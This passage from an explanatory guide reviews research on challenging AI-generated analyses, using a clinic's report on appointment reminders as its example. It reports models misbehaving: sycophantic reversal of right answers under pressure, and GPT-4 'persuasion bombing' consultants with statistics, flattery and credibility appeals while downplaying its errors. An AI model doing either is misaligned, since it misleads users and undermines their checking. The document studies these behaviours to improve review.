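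Larger models also do better when challenged, but challenges can still lower their accuracy. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) compares the rate at which models abandon right answers with the rate at which they correct wrong ones. The ratio of the first rate to the second fell from 3.9 in a model with 1.5 billion parameters to 0.7 in one with 14 billion. At a ratio of 0.7, challenges lower accuracy if more than 59% (1 ÷ 1.7) of the model's initial answers are right.

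Some errors persist when a model is asked to reconsider. *Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) collected 81 trivia answers that a small model had got wrong and repeated when asked again. Further asking, up to the fifth turn of the conversation, corrected two of them, and asking in a new conversation corrected none. In tests on four models, giving the model a retrieved sentence that contained the right answer corrected 67% to 76% of such errors.

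Tran's and Lee's results are consistent with each other if the type of question matters. A model can often work out an answer again, but thinking for longer won't help it recall a fact it never learned. For example, the clinic's model can recalculate the rate of missed appointments from 80 out of 1,000, but it can't work out whether the receptionists changed what they count.

### How to challenge an answer

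As with a disconfirmation prompt, the manager should ask for a specific fault and the evidence for it. The manager could write "Recalculate the rate from the booking records, show each step and quote any entry that contradicts the brief" instead of "Are you sure it's 8%?" Sonnet 4.6's recalculations and Tran's retrieved sentences both support this approach, although neither involved a whole report.

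The evidence has to be relevant to the answer. In Tran's tests, retrieved sentences that did not contain the right answer corrected at most 16% of persistent errors and led models to abandon up to 70% of right answers. Telling the model to be careful is not enough either. Lee instructed Qwen3-4B not to change its answer without a reason, but the instruction made no measurable difference when replies were short.

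A model can also be less likely to abandon a wrong answer when the answer includes working. Huang and Zhang replaced Sonnet 4.6's answers with a calculation that went wrong in one round. When a user disputed the result, the model was 29 to 41 points less likely to abandon it than when the answer gave the wrong value without working. This is another reason for someone at the clinic to compare the quoted entries with the records.

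A challenge also shouldn't reveal which answer the manager expects. Gupta and colleagues found that naming an answer made small open models 14 to 49 points more likely to give it. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026), a user who insisted on a wrong answer cut accuracy by 33 points in one model and 13 in another, even though the models had complete evidence. Naming the right answer corrects many errors, but a manager who already knows it can correct the brief directly.

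Neutral questions can work well when there is a clear fault to find. When the student in Apostolakis and colleagues' tests asked only "Is my work correct?", every model identified at least 90% of the planted errors. But GPT-5.2 abandoned 72 right answers after a question that named no alternative, so a reversal after a neutral question can still be wrong.

If the model changes its answer without giving a reason that somebody can check, the manager should check both answers. This keeps unjustified reversals out of the brief, but it can take a lot of time. When asked "Are you sure?", GPT-5.2 changed at least 78 answers, and the manager would have had to check all of them to find 6 corrections. Gemini 3 Pro changed at least 9, of which 7 were corrections.

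Suppose the manager says that the reminders can't have worked, and the model replies that the manager is right and that the new recording rule caused the fall. The model has only replaced one unsupported cause with another, and the clinic still needs to recount its appointments.

A reaffirmation deserves no more trust than a reversal, although a fluent defence may be more persuasive. After GPT-5.2 was asked "Are you sure?", 61 of its right answers were still right and 61 of its wrong answers were still wrong. If it repeated all of those wrong answers, only half of the answers it repeated were right, compared with 66.5% of its answers before the question. Some of the 61 may have changed to other wrong answers, in which case the share would be somewhat higher than half. Under the same assumption that all the wrong answers were repeated, the share for Gemini 3 Pro rose from 84.5% to 87%.

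Asking for a confidence rating may add just as little. Saadat and Nemzer asked each model to rate its confidence in each answer from 1 to 100, then added the rating to its score if the answer was right and subtracted it if wrong. Gemini had the highest total, 13,795, which they interpret as a sign that its confidence matched its accuracy. But it got 169 answers right and 31 wrong, so it would have scored 13,800 by rating its confidence at 100 every time.

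## Who should do the challenging: the same model, a fresh session or another model

When a model repeats its answer under challenge, whatever caused a mistake in the first answer may also have affected the second. The manager can ask for a second opinion instead, but its value depends on how independent it is of the first. Two reviewers are independent if knowing that one missed a fault doesn't help predict whether the other missed it too.

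Suppose the manager thinks the brief's causal claim has a 50% chance of being right, and asks a reviewer who approves 90% of sound claims and 40% of faulty ones. An approval multiplies the odds by 0.9 ÷ 0.4, or 2.25, so the probability rises to 69%. Approval from a second, independent reviewer of the same quality raises it to 84%. If the second reviewer always gives the same verdict as the first, the probability stays at 69%.

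In same-session review, the least independent option, the model checks its brief in the conversation that produced it. In fresh-session review, the same model checks the brief in a new conversation. In cross-model review, a different model checks it.

### Mistakes in the model's own words

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tests whether models fail to correct a mistake because it appears in their own reply. In one version of each test, the user's message contains a question and a wrong answer, such as "1 + 1 is 3", and the model responds. In the other, Tsui puts the same wrong answer into the model's reply and lets the model continue. If a model corrects the mistake in the user's message but not in its own reply, the failure can't be due to a lack of knowledge.

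Tsui measures the difference as a "blind spot":

blind spot = 1 − (share corrected in the model's own reply ÷ share corrected in the user's message)

On trivial questions, Claude Sonnet 4 reached the right answer 99.7% of the time when the mistake was in the user's message, but only 42.7% of the time when it was in the model's own reply. This relative drop in accuracy, called its blind spot, was 57% (1 − 0.427 ÷ 0.997). The average blind spot across 14 open models without reasoning training was 64.5%, meaning that for every 100 mistakes such a model would correct in a user's message, it would correct only about 36 in its own reply. The tests included 286 trivial questions, 1,313 school mathematics problems with planted errors, and 448 problems with errors that models had really made.

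Adding the word "Wait" after the mistake cut the blind spot by 89.3% on average, although it gave the model no new information. Tsui attributes the blind spot to training examples, which mostly show polished answers and rarely show anyone noticing and correcting a mistake. Training one small model on 5,306 examples with more corrections cut its blind spot by 76%. Models trained to reason at length had little or no blind spot.

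A manager can't easily use this trick, because users of most commercial models can't write part of the model's reply. Typing "Wait, is that right?" as a new message is closer to the bare challenges that made GPT-5.2 abandon right answers. Tsui also never asked the models to review anything. The test measures whether a model stops to correct itself while writing, which is only part of what same-session review requires.

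Real mistakes were also much harder to correct than planted ones. When Tsui showed three small models their own uncorrected mistakes as if a user had made them, the models fixed only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Tsui therefore treats the 64.5% as a result of the test's design, not as an estimate of how often models miss their own errors in everyday use.

### The same texts under ten kinds of review

If the blind spot were the main problem, moving the brief to a fresh session should help a lot, because the model would no longer see it as its own reply. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested this along with cross-model review. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote ten pieces of Python code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. Five errors were then planted in each, for a total of 150.

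The 900 sessions covered ten kinds of review, with 90 sessions each. Song later excluded 14 failed sessions and a run of 30 whose records looked unreliable. The table gives average recall (the share of planted errors that a review found), precision (the share of its findings that matched a planted error) and F1, a score that combines the two.

| Reviewer | What it saw | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
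| GPT-5.4 | Text and original request | 38.4% | 28.6% | 32.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | Text only | 39.8% | 27.5% | 32.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Text only | 29.3% | 29.2% | 29.0% |
| Claude, fresh session | Text only | 27.1% | 31.5% | 28.6% |
| Claude, same session | Whole conversation | 28.3% | 26.2% | 27.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Text only | 23.9% | 34.2% | 27.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Text and original request | 24.9% | 30.6% | 26.8% |
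| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Text and original request | 20.0% | 35.1% | 24.0% |
| Claude, fresh session | Text and original request | 21.8% | 27.4% | 23.8% |
| Claude, same session, second review | Whole conversation and first review | 22.7% | 21.0% | 21.7% |

On average, every kind of review found less than 40% of the planted errors. Precision is probably higher than measured, because any real fault that Song hadn't planted counted as a false alarm.

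The fresh session scored only 1.5 points higher than a single same-session review, a difference that could easily be chance. Song's earlier *Cross-Context Review* (2026) had claimed a clear advantage for the fresh session, but a corrected version withdrew the claim. The original test used only the first of three runs, in which the fresh session scored 37.2%, compared with 25.0% and 23.7% in the other two. Song also found that 92% of the findings in one same-session run appeared word for word in the script that had saved them, so they might not have been the model's real output. Including that run, which had an unusually low score, would have made the fresh session's advantage statistically significant.

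Only the second same-session review differed significantly from the fresh session. For that review, Claude was told that it might have missed something and should concentrate on parts it hadn't mentioned before. Precision fell from 26.2% to 21.0% and recall also fell, so the extra request seems to have led Claude to criticize more without finding more faults.

A fresh session may help so little because it uses the same model. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six small models answer questions about medical images and then judge wrong answers in fresh sessions, without being told which model had written them. All six were more likely to accept their own wrong answers than those of other models, with odds 2.3 to 8.5 times higher after allowing for how lenient each model was and how convincing each model's errors were. For a model that accepts 60% of other models'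 errors, odds 2.3 times higher would mean accepting about 78% of its own.

Hiding the answer and asking the model to solve the problem again didn't help much either, because the model repeated the same or a compatible error 79% of the time. A narrower check by Jin and colleagues worked better. They identified the visual detail on which two rival answers disagreed and had a fresh session report that detail without seeing either answer. This caught 23.9% of the wrong answers that the model had accepted, but also overturned 12.1% of the right ones.

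Similarly, the clinic could give a fresh session the booking records, but not the brief, and ask it to count missed appointments among patients without a mobile. The model then can't adjust its count to fit the claim about reminders.

### What the second model added

A reviewer with an average score can still be useful if it finds faults that the other reviewer misses. In the first run of Song's experiment, a fresh Claude session found 56 of the 150 errors and GPT-5.4 found 64, each seeing only the text. Their findings overlapped on 35 errors, so together they found 85 (56.7%). Two fresh Claude sessions together found 64 (42.7%). The 14-point difference is statistically significant.

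The two models were still far from independent. Claude found 56 of the 150 errors and GPT-5.4 found 64. If their results had been independent, about 24 errors (56 × 64 ÷ 150) would have been found by both models and about 54 by neither. The actual figures were 35 and 65, probably because some errors were harder for any reviewer to find. Gemini 2.5 Pro, added as a third reviewer, found only two more errors, which raised the total from 56.7% to 58.0%.

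The advantage may also have come from GPT-5.4's ability rather than from using a different model. On the 29 texts where Song could make the comparison, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 of 145 errors and one review from each model found 82, a difference that could be due to chance. The two Gemini models also came from a different developer, but neither scored significantly higher or lower than Claude in a fresh session.

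In the breakdown by error type, every reviewer except the fresh Claude session had seen the original request. The fourth type, which Song calls a recoverability gap, seems to match a question in the prompt about what a reader could misunderstand.

| Planted error | Claude, same session | Claude, fresh session | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual error | 50% | 48% | 35% | 48% | 58% |
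| Internal contradiction | 35% | 37% | 33% | 38% | 53% |
| Unsuitable for its real setting | 18% | 13% | 9% | 9% | 26% |
| Recoverability gap | 18% | 19% | 7% | 16% | 34% |
| Something missing | 20% | 19% | 17% | 14% | 21% |

GPT-5.4 had the highest rate for every type, but was barely ahead on missing material. Song didn't test these differences for significance.

The results also depended on the kind of text. On code, Claude in a fresh session had an F1 of 40.7%, compared with 37.2% for GPT-5.4 with the request and 29.8% without it. On tutorials, every cross-model condition had a higher F1 (30.1% to 42.1%) than every condition in which Claude reviewed its own work (17.4% to 24.5%). The clinic's brief is more like a tutorial than a Python function, so these results favour having another model review it.

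A smaller test used 12 news articles and a list of 43 errors taken from analyses of them by the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact. GPT-5.4 found 76.7% of the errors, fresh Claude sessions found 55.8%, and the two together found 86.0%. However, each model had three attempts, and no more than 16% of any reviewer's findings matched a listed error.

In 136 cases, outside models also seem to have wrongly marked a tool or feature in the text as nonexistent, probably because their training data didn't cover it. If the clinic's booking software is new, an outside model might reject a true statement about it for the same reason.

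Song's study is a single-author preprint, and several weaknesses affect its main result. One model wrote all the texts, which were software-related and in Korean. A program matched the reviewers' findings to the planted errors, partly by comparing keywords, and nobody checked its results by hand. It could count a finding as correct if the reviewer named the right line but described the wrong problem. In the first run, 20 of Claude's 30 fresh-session reviews were in English while the answer key was in Korean, so the program may have undercounted what Claude found.

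GPT-5.4 also ran in a tool that could read files, and Song doesn't know which folder it was using. None of its findings mentioned the answer key, but this doesn't prove that the model never saw the key. The 56.7% and 42.7% are the highest totals from the runs that Song combined. Totals were as low as 44.7% for other pairings of the two models and 30.0% for other pairs of Claude sessions. When Song repeated the comparison on published results from older models, a second model added only half a point, which could be chance.

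*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) provides better support for using another model. The study tested 37 open models on nine sets of problems. It measured a reviewer's gain as the share of accepted answers that were right minus the share of all answers that were right. If a model gets 60% of its answers right, and 75% of those the reviewer accepts are right, the gain is 15 points. Gains were smallest when a model reviewed itself, somewhat larger when it reviewed another model from its own family, and largest when it reviewed a model from a different family.

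Models that were better at the problems were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own model family. Reasoning models gained almost nothing from reviewing their own answers, and Lu and colleagues suspect these models had already done most of the checking while answering. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of the answers from Qwen3, a reasoning family, but in 1% to 2% of those from two older families. A program could mark the answers to these problems, so the gains from reviewing a report may differ in size.

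### How many votes a panel is worth

A team could also have a panel of models vote on a claim. However, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* that models from different companies often make the same mistakes, while voting assumes that they make different ones. On one public leaderboard with 71 models, when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choice among the three wrong answers. On another leaderboard with 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

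Models from the same company made more similar errors, and so did more accurate models, even when their companies and designs differed. Models sold under different brand names can also behave almost identically. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two models.

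A model that marks another's work against its own answers approves any mistake it would have made itself. In Kim and colleagues' tests, models overrated weaker models for this reason, especially those from the same company. They also underrated stronger models by marking their correct answers as wrong.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, calculated how much a panel loses because of shared errors. Nine models from seven families read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether one followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. The right answer was the one that most of 100 people had chosen. Kohli used a formula from survey statistics, where interviewing nine members of one family gives less information than interviewing nine strangers:

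effective votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Here k is the number of models, and φ is the average correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. For the nine models, φ was 0.391, so they were equivalent to 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 9 ÷ 4.128, or 2.18 independent votes.

Lower correlation helps more than extra models. The second row below applies the same formula to models with a correlation of only 0.1.

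| Average correlation | 2 models | 3 models | 5 models | 9 models | Unlimited models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.391, as Kohli measured | 1.4 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| 0.1, for comparison | 1.8 | 2.5 | 3.6 | 5.0 | 10 |

Three models with a correlation of 0.1 would be worth almost as much as an unlimited number with Kohli's correlation.

The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member 71.8%. On two similar sets of questions, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. A team can't know in advance which member is best, but it can find out by testing the models on questions with known answers.

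All nine models agreed on 319 of the 1,000 pairs, and they were wrong on 9.1% of these. If their errors had been independent, the figure would have been about 0.02%. Choosing one model from each family didn't help, because the best models from different families failed on the same pairs. The highest correlation, 0.60, was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike.

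Some of the correlation comes from questions on which people also disagree. But even on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was equivalent to only 2.67 independent votes. Kohli estimates that ten people would be equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes on the three sets of questions, assuming the people are interchangeable.

Kohli's models are now old, but newer ones share errors too. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) had models assess answers and essays against written criteria. They looked at the most confident errors of Jev, a model that returns a probability for each permitted verdict and writes no text. GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash repeated those errors in 96.0% of their verdicts on those cases, compared with about 50% expected if errors were independent. Larger models from the same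 three companies also repeated them. The study treated human ratings as correct, so some of these "errors" may only mean that models mark more strictly than people do.

A panel that votes can also discard good findings. Song's two reviewers together found 85 errors, but requiring both to report an error would have kept only 35. When the aim is to find errors, the manager should collect all the reviewers' findings and check each one against the records.

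### Debate at equal cost

In a debate, several models answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own. Debate often beats a single answer, but it uses much more computing, so a fair comparison is with another method that uses the same amount. The usual alternative is to ask one model the same question several times, in separate sessions, and take the most common answer.

*Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) compares a three-round debate among three small models with nine separate answers from one model. The debate did no better on arithmetic, school mathematics or general knowledge, and 2.3 points worse on common-sense questions. Nearly all the benefit of debating came from the first exchange. Teams of different models corrected 63.7% of wrong first-round majorities, compared with 42.9% for teams of identical models.

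*Think More or Read More?* (2026) attributes the disappointing result to the share of its budget each model uses to read the other models' answers, which leaves less for its own reasoning. Across 980 comparisons with equal budgets, separate answers did at least as well as debate in 93%, and debate was significantly better in only 0.5%. The difference nearly disappeared when the budget was large.

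Other comparisons had mostly similar results. In *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026), debate did slightly better than voting on average, but its wins and losses largely cancelled out. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) compared copies of one model that debated each other with copies that revised their answers alone. On hard general-knowledge questions, the copies working alone did at least as well as those that debated, for all three models tested.

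*RedDebate* (2025) is an exception, because debate beat self-criticism when both were allowed the same amount of written output. But it measured whether models gave unsafe responses, which is a different problem from finding faults in an analysis. None of the other comparisons tested debate on a report either, so this evidence gives the clinic no reason to pay for a debate before trying separate reviews.

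### Choosing a reviewer for the clinic's brief

The manager should start by opening a new conversation. This takes almost no effort and avoids a second review in the same session, which did worse in Song's experiment. The new conversation should include the brief and the booking records, but not the earlier exchange about whether reminders work.

If the clinic can pay for two reviews, one should come from a strong model by another developer. Song's results suggest that a mixed pair, with one review from each model, finds more faults than two reviews by the original model, and Lu and colleagues' results are consistent with this. If the only outside model available is weak, a second fresh session with the original model is probably just as good. Having a strong outside model review the brief twice is also reasonable, since Song found no significant advantage for the mixed pair over two GPT-5.4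 reviews.

The clinic can test how much a second reviewer adds by planting faults in old briefs. Suppose it plants 20, and its usual reviewer finds 10. One candidate also finds 10, but nine are the same, so the pair finds 11. Another candidate finds only eight, but four are new, so that pair finds 14. The second candidate is the better partner, even though it finds fewer faults alone. With only 20 faults, a difference of one or two may be due to chance.

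The reviewers will produce false alarms, and the manager can't rely on their severity labels to filter them out. In Song's experiment, outside models labelled 55% of their unmatched findings "major" or "critical". This is another reason for the prompt to ask for the sentence at fault and the record that would confirm the error.

The manager shouldn't rely on agreement between the reviewers to decide whether the reminders worked. With the correlation Kohli reports, two approving models count as about 1.4 independent votes, and the manager still has to ask the receptionists what changed in March.

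## What people do with the challenge

Suppose the clinic's manager now has the draft brief, a list of findings from two reviewers and until Friday to decide about the reminders. The findings matter only if the manager acts on them. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews studies of people who take advice from AI and separates three things that these studies often treat as one. Scepticism is recognising that an answer may need checking, verification is checking it against another source, and reliance is letting it affect a decision.

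A challenge can fail at each point. The manager may never doubt the 8%, or may ask the model about it and come away persuaded but no better informed. Or the manager may find the new recording rule and renew the reminders anyway. Nearly all the studies in the review measured reliance, but few measured scepticism directly, so they often show that people accepted a wrong answer but not whether they doubted it.

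### Questions that nobody asks

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. *Think Before You Accept* (Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec, 2026) measured a similar tendency in a data science course at a US university. Students wrote a short proposal, and GPT-4.1 suggested eight revisions, four of which the researchers had designed to be flawed. The screen displayed a warning that AI content can include mistakes.

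Of the 62 students who could accept the whole list at once, 20 (32%) did so. Making students decide on each suggestion separately hardly helped, since 20 of 65 (31%) still accepted all eight. These 20 took a median of 53 seconds, or less than seven seconds per suggestion, while the others in their group took about two minutes.

The warning may have done little because it applied equally to every suggestion. In one experiment that Blanchard and colleagues review, the standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes didn't change how readily medical students took its diagnostic advice. In another, measures that drew attention to sources made people more sceptical of AI in general but didn't reduce the influence of specific false claims. Descriptions of where a system tends to fail worked better, helping people catch errors in three kinds of task. For the clinic, "The model can't detect changes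 in how staff record appointments" would probably be a more useful warning than "AI can make mistakes".

An explanation can also discourage questions. In a 2025 experiment by Sunnie Kim and others, people rated answers with explanations more highly, asked fewer follow-up questions about them and relied more on them when they were wrong. People relied less on wrong answers that came with sources or contained noticeable inconsistencies. Blanchard and colleagues suggest that a source makes an answer easier to check, whereas an explanation may only make it feel complete. The brief should therefore include the booking records behind the 8%, which would help the manager more than a paragraph on why reminders work.

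### When questions bring more persuasion

Questioning an AI's analysis doesn't guarantee a useful answer. *GenAI as a Power Persuader*, a working paper by Steven Randazzo and colleagues, describes how management consultants at Boston Consulting Group questioned GPT-4 while analysing a fictitious company's clothing brands to recommend one for investment. According to Walsh, in *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*, the researchers logged 4,339 prompts from 72 consultants and classified the persuasive tactics in GPT-4's replies. Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, gives the sample as 244. Walsh describes the 72 as consultants who tried to check the output, so both figures could be right if only those 72 of the 244 did so.

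The consultants questioned the model in three ways, which Ferrazzi and Smith, in *AI doesn’t just make mistakes. It defends them*, list as checking facts, exposing flaws and pushing back. GPT-4 mostly defended its recommendation, and did so more intensely the more they questioned it. The researchers call this "persuasion bombing". Walsh describes three stages:

1. The model added statistics and other information that supported its original recommendation.
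2. If the consultant pressed further, it apologised, flattered the consultant and gave assurances about its effort and openness, but didn't change the recommendation.
3. If the questions continued, it used a wider mix of appeals to its own credibility, to logic and to its partnership with the consultant.

Some replies presented errors as minor, and one apologised for "the confusion" before telling the consultant that they hadn't supplied any financial data. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* warns that large amounts of unrequested analysis could overwhelm people and lead them to override their own expert judgment.

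This seems to contradict the FlipFlop experiment, in which models often gave up their answers when challenged. The tasks may explain the difference. A model can easily replace a one-word classification, but an investment recommendation already has a long argument behind it in the conversation. Similarly, Huang and Zhang found on a smaller scale that Claude Sonnet 4.6 was less likely to abandon a wrong number if its answer included working. This explanation is a guess, and the FlipFlop experiment also used different models and challenges.

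Stephen Downes, who writes about education technology, objects that the study used a 2023 version of GPT-4 and that the consultants' task may not have a correct answer. If it doesn't, the model could reasonably defend its choice, as a business student might. A count of persuasive tactics also can't show whether they led the consultants to make worse decisions.

Newer evidence leaves little doubt that models can persuade capable people. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, with 18,978 conversations, in which AI systems were more persuasive than professional canvassers and world championship debaters. Their advantage seems to come from producing more information faster. After coaching, the human experts could match an AI limited to human reply speed and message length. The experiments measured persuasion rather than how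 well people review an analysis, but persuasion bombing also began with a large volume of information.

Being able to question an AI system may even increase misplaced trust. *Don't Just Translate, Agitate* (Suh, Alperin and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 306 people decided on loan applications with help from AI predictions. Some could ask a language model about the predictions, while others had a fixed display or a simpler question-and-answer program. The language model's explanations were natural and persuasive, and people trusted the system even when its predictions were wrong.

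Randazzo and colleagues recommend checking facts outside the chat and using another model as a critic. The manager can also limit the reply, for example by asking for "one figure, the record it comes from and nothing else". That leaves less room for persuasion, although none of these studies tested such a limit on replies to a reviewer's questions.

### Explanations that hide mistakes

A good explanation should make a wrong answer easier to reject. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, call this property error verifiability and propose a way to measure it. They first have a reader judge answers without explanations, and sort the answers into four groups:

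- wrong answers that the reader accepted
- wrong answers that the reader rejected
- right answers that the reader rejected
- right answers that the reader accepted

A reader then judges the same answers with the model's explanations. The score is the average share of correct judgments across the four groups:

verifiability = (share correct in group 1 + group 2 + group 3 + group 4) ÷ 4

Giving the groups equal weight prevents a reader who approves everything from scoring well. If a model is right 90% of the time, that reader is also right 90% of the time, but scores 0 in both groups of wrong answers and 1 in both groups of right answers. The average is 0.5, no better than guessing.

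Zhu and colleagues tested 19 undergraduates on answers to 40 competition mathematics problems. Each student judged eight answers without the model's working and eight with it. Their judgments were right 83.6% of the time without the working and 80.9% with it. There is no sign that the working helped, and the difference could easily be chance, since it amounts to about four of the 152 judgments of each kind.

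Explanations helped language models acting as readers much more. When these models had to judge at once, explanations raised their accuracy from 55% to 85%. But the models also reached 85% without explanations if they could reason first. An explanation may therefore be most useful to a reader who hasn't worked through the problem. The manager can divide 80 missed appointments by 1,000 without help, so the model's account of the division adds nothing.

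More accurate models did not give more useful explanations. Among seven models, the most accurate tended to have some of the lowest verifiability scores, mainly because readers missed more of their wrong answers. Explanations from Tulu 3.1, a small open model, also became less useful for catching errors after preference training. Before it, they enabled readers to catch 72% of the wrong school mathematics answers that had fooled them without explanations, compared with 60% afterwards. Zhu and colleagues suspect that preference training makes all explanations more fluent, including those for wrong answers. The readers in these comparisons were language models, and some of the models tested are now old.

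One study tested rewriting explanations without changing the answers. In its reflect-and-rephrase method, a model compares the response with several other responses to the same question, notes where they disagree, and rewrites the explanation to present these disagreements as explicit doubts. For factual questions, the study also tested a second method, in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 checked each claim and the rewritten explanation flagged the doubtful ones.

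The table shows the range of changes in verifiability, in points on a 0-to-100 scale, across three small models and two sets of questions of each kind.

| Type of rewriting | Mathematics | Factual questions |
|---|---|---|
| Clearer, simpler or more formal style | −8.0 to +3.0 | −1.4 to +4.3 |
| Reflect-and-rephrase | +2.4 to +8.3 | −6.9 to +3.6 |
| Flags from a stronger model's fact-check | not tested | +2.6 to +8.6 |

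Reflect-and-rephrase helped every model on both sets of mathematics problems but had mixed effects on factual questions. Other attempts at a calculation can reveal a wrong step, but a fact still needs checking against something outside the model. Making explanations sound less certain didn't help much either. Hedging every explanation worked at least as well as hedging only those with the lowest model confidence, because that confidence didn't predict errors well.

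The readers in these tests were again language models, so the gains could differ for people. The clinic could still use the idea by running the analysis in three fresh sessions and noting beside each figure any session that produced a different result.

### Having to give a reason

Another approach is cognitive forcing, which means designing an interface so that people must commit to a judgment or a reason before they accept advice. Some designs delay the AI's suggestion or make people ask for it. Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested such designs on nutrition decisions in an early experiment, published in 2021. Suh and colleagues report that the designs helped people decide correctly when the AI was wrong. But people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most.

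A person who rejects all advice never accepts bad advice, so a fair test of measures that prompt people to question AI advice must also count how often they reject good advice. Zhu and colleagues interpret earlier research, including Buçinca's, as showing that these measures reduce overreliance but do not make people better at accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones.

Tao and colleagues' newer experiment had a better result. They asked all students to accept or reject each suggestion, and randomly assigned some to also write a brief reason each time. The flawed suggestions were a fabricated or misapplied theory with fictitious references, an irrelevant source of data, an illogical reading of possible results, and a structure unsuited to a proposal.

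| | Selected only (65 students) | Had to give reasons (64 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed suggestions accepted | 65% | 41% |
| Sound suggestions accepted | 81% | 86% |
| Students who accepted all eight | 31% | 16% |
| Median time, students who accepted all eight | 53 seconds | 123 seconds |
| Median time, other students | 121 seconds | 297 seconds |

Students who had to give reasons accepted fewer flawed suggestions of all four kinds. They accepted slightly more sound suggestions, though that difference could be chance, so there was no sign that requiring reasons made students reject good advice. Flawed suggestions made up about 45% of what students accepted when they didn't have to give reasons and about 32% when they did.

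Among students who didn't accept every suggestion, those who gave reasons took about three minutes longer over the eight decisions, or 22 seconds per suggestion. At that rate, giving reasons for 15 findings on the clinic's brief would add about five and a half minutes. Checking records would take longer.

Students who gave reasons still accepted 41% of the flawed suggestions, and many of their reasons were thin. Some wrote only "stronger evidence" or "it's reasonable". Others repeated the benefits claimed in the suggestion, such as better flow, without asking whether those benefits applied to the proposal. Some students rejected every flawed suggestion with the same words, "Not really necessary", which could reflect careful judgment or a wish to finish.

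People can also make a correct decision for a bad reason. Only 14 of the students who rejected the fabricated theory mentioned that it might be false. Another 18 rejected it only because it contradicted their argument or seemed irrelevant to it. A manager who likes the reminders could reject a true finding about the recording rule for the same reason.

The experiment has other limits. Half of the suggestions were flawed, far more than students would normally see, so the acceptance rates don't show how people behave in everyday use. The experiment covered ungraded work in one course, and nobody assessed whether the revised proposals were better. Tao and colleagues can't separate the effect of giving a reason from that of spending more time, or from the hint that some suggestions might be flawed. But if suspicion alone explained the result, students should have accepted fewer sound suggestions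 too.

Knowledge of the subject may determine who benefits from the challenge. Some students recognised the false theory because they already knew research on learning, and one noticed that the journal's name sounded invented. Tao and colleagues worry that having to give reasons will mostly help people who are already well prepared, but they had no measure of prior knowledge, so they couldn't test this. In a medical study that Blanchard and colleagues review, a strong model didn't make up for what its users couldn't judge. Members of the public using leading models identified the relevant conditions less often than the models did alone, and no more often than people using their usual resources.

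The clinic should therefore give each finding to the person who knows most about it. A receptionist needs just seconds to assess a claim about how staff count missed appointments, while the manager might only be able to judge whether it sounds plausible.

### Acting on what the challenge finds

A manager reading another model's critique of the brief has to separate sound criticism from bad, much like Tao's students. Most of the criticism may not be useful, as GiveWell found. Suh and colleagues point out that people using AI at work have limited time and often prioritize making the decision over checking the AI. If the manager can't check all the findings by Friday, they should first check those that would change the decision about the reminders.

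Whether people like a critic is a poor guide to whether it helps them. Suh and colleagues describe a study in which a language model played devil's advocate while groups considered another AI system's recommendations. Participants found the devil's advocate useful for developing appropriate trust in those recommendations, but that doesn't show that the groups made better decisions. Blanchard and colleagues review a study of car shopping in which people found an AI search tool more satisfying than ordinary search even when it led them to less accurate decisions.

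*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared four versions of GPT-5.4 mini that differed only in their instructions. One, called objective, put accuracy before agreement and kept its position unless the user offered new evidence or a good reason. Two others flattered and agreed with the user, one more strongly than the other, and the fourth had no special instructions. On factual questions under repeated pressure, the objective version was right 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the version without special instructions and 8.7% for the most agreeable one.

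They then gave 200 people one of the versions to discuss policy with, and gave another 198 people one to comment on their emails. People rated the objective version as less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, and less trustworthy than the one without instructions. Its accuracy brought no visible benefit in these tasks, since the quality of the final emails and how often people changed their opinions did not differ significantly between versions. But people who discussed policy with it were more likely to lose some confidence in their views than those who used the version without instructions.

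If the clinic chose its AI reviewer by asking staff which one they liked, it could end up with the one that backs down most easily. The test with planted faults avoids this. For each fault, staff can also record whether the reviewer found it and whether the person reading the review accepted the finding. If the reviewer found eight faults and the manager accepted only three, the clinic's main problem is that the manager isn't accepting correct findings, and a better model won't solve that.

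For a live brief, the manager can write a short entry for each finding that could affect the decision. Tao and colleagues recommend telling people what to examine and what evidence to look for, because asking only for a reason invites replies like "not necessary". The clinic's form could ask:

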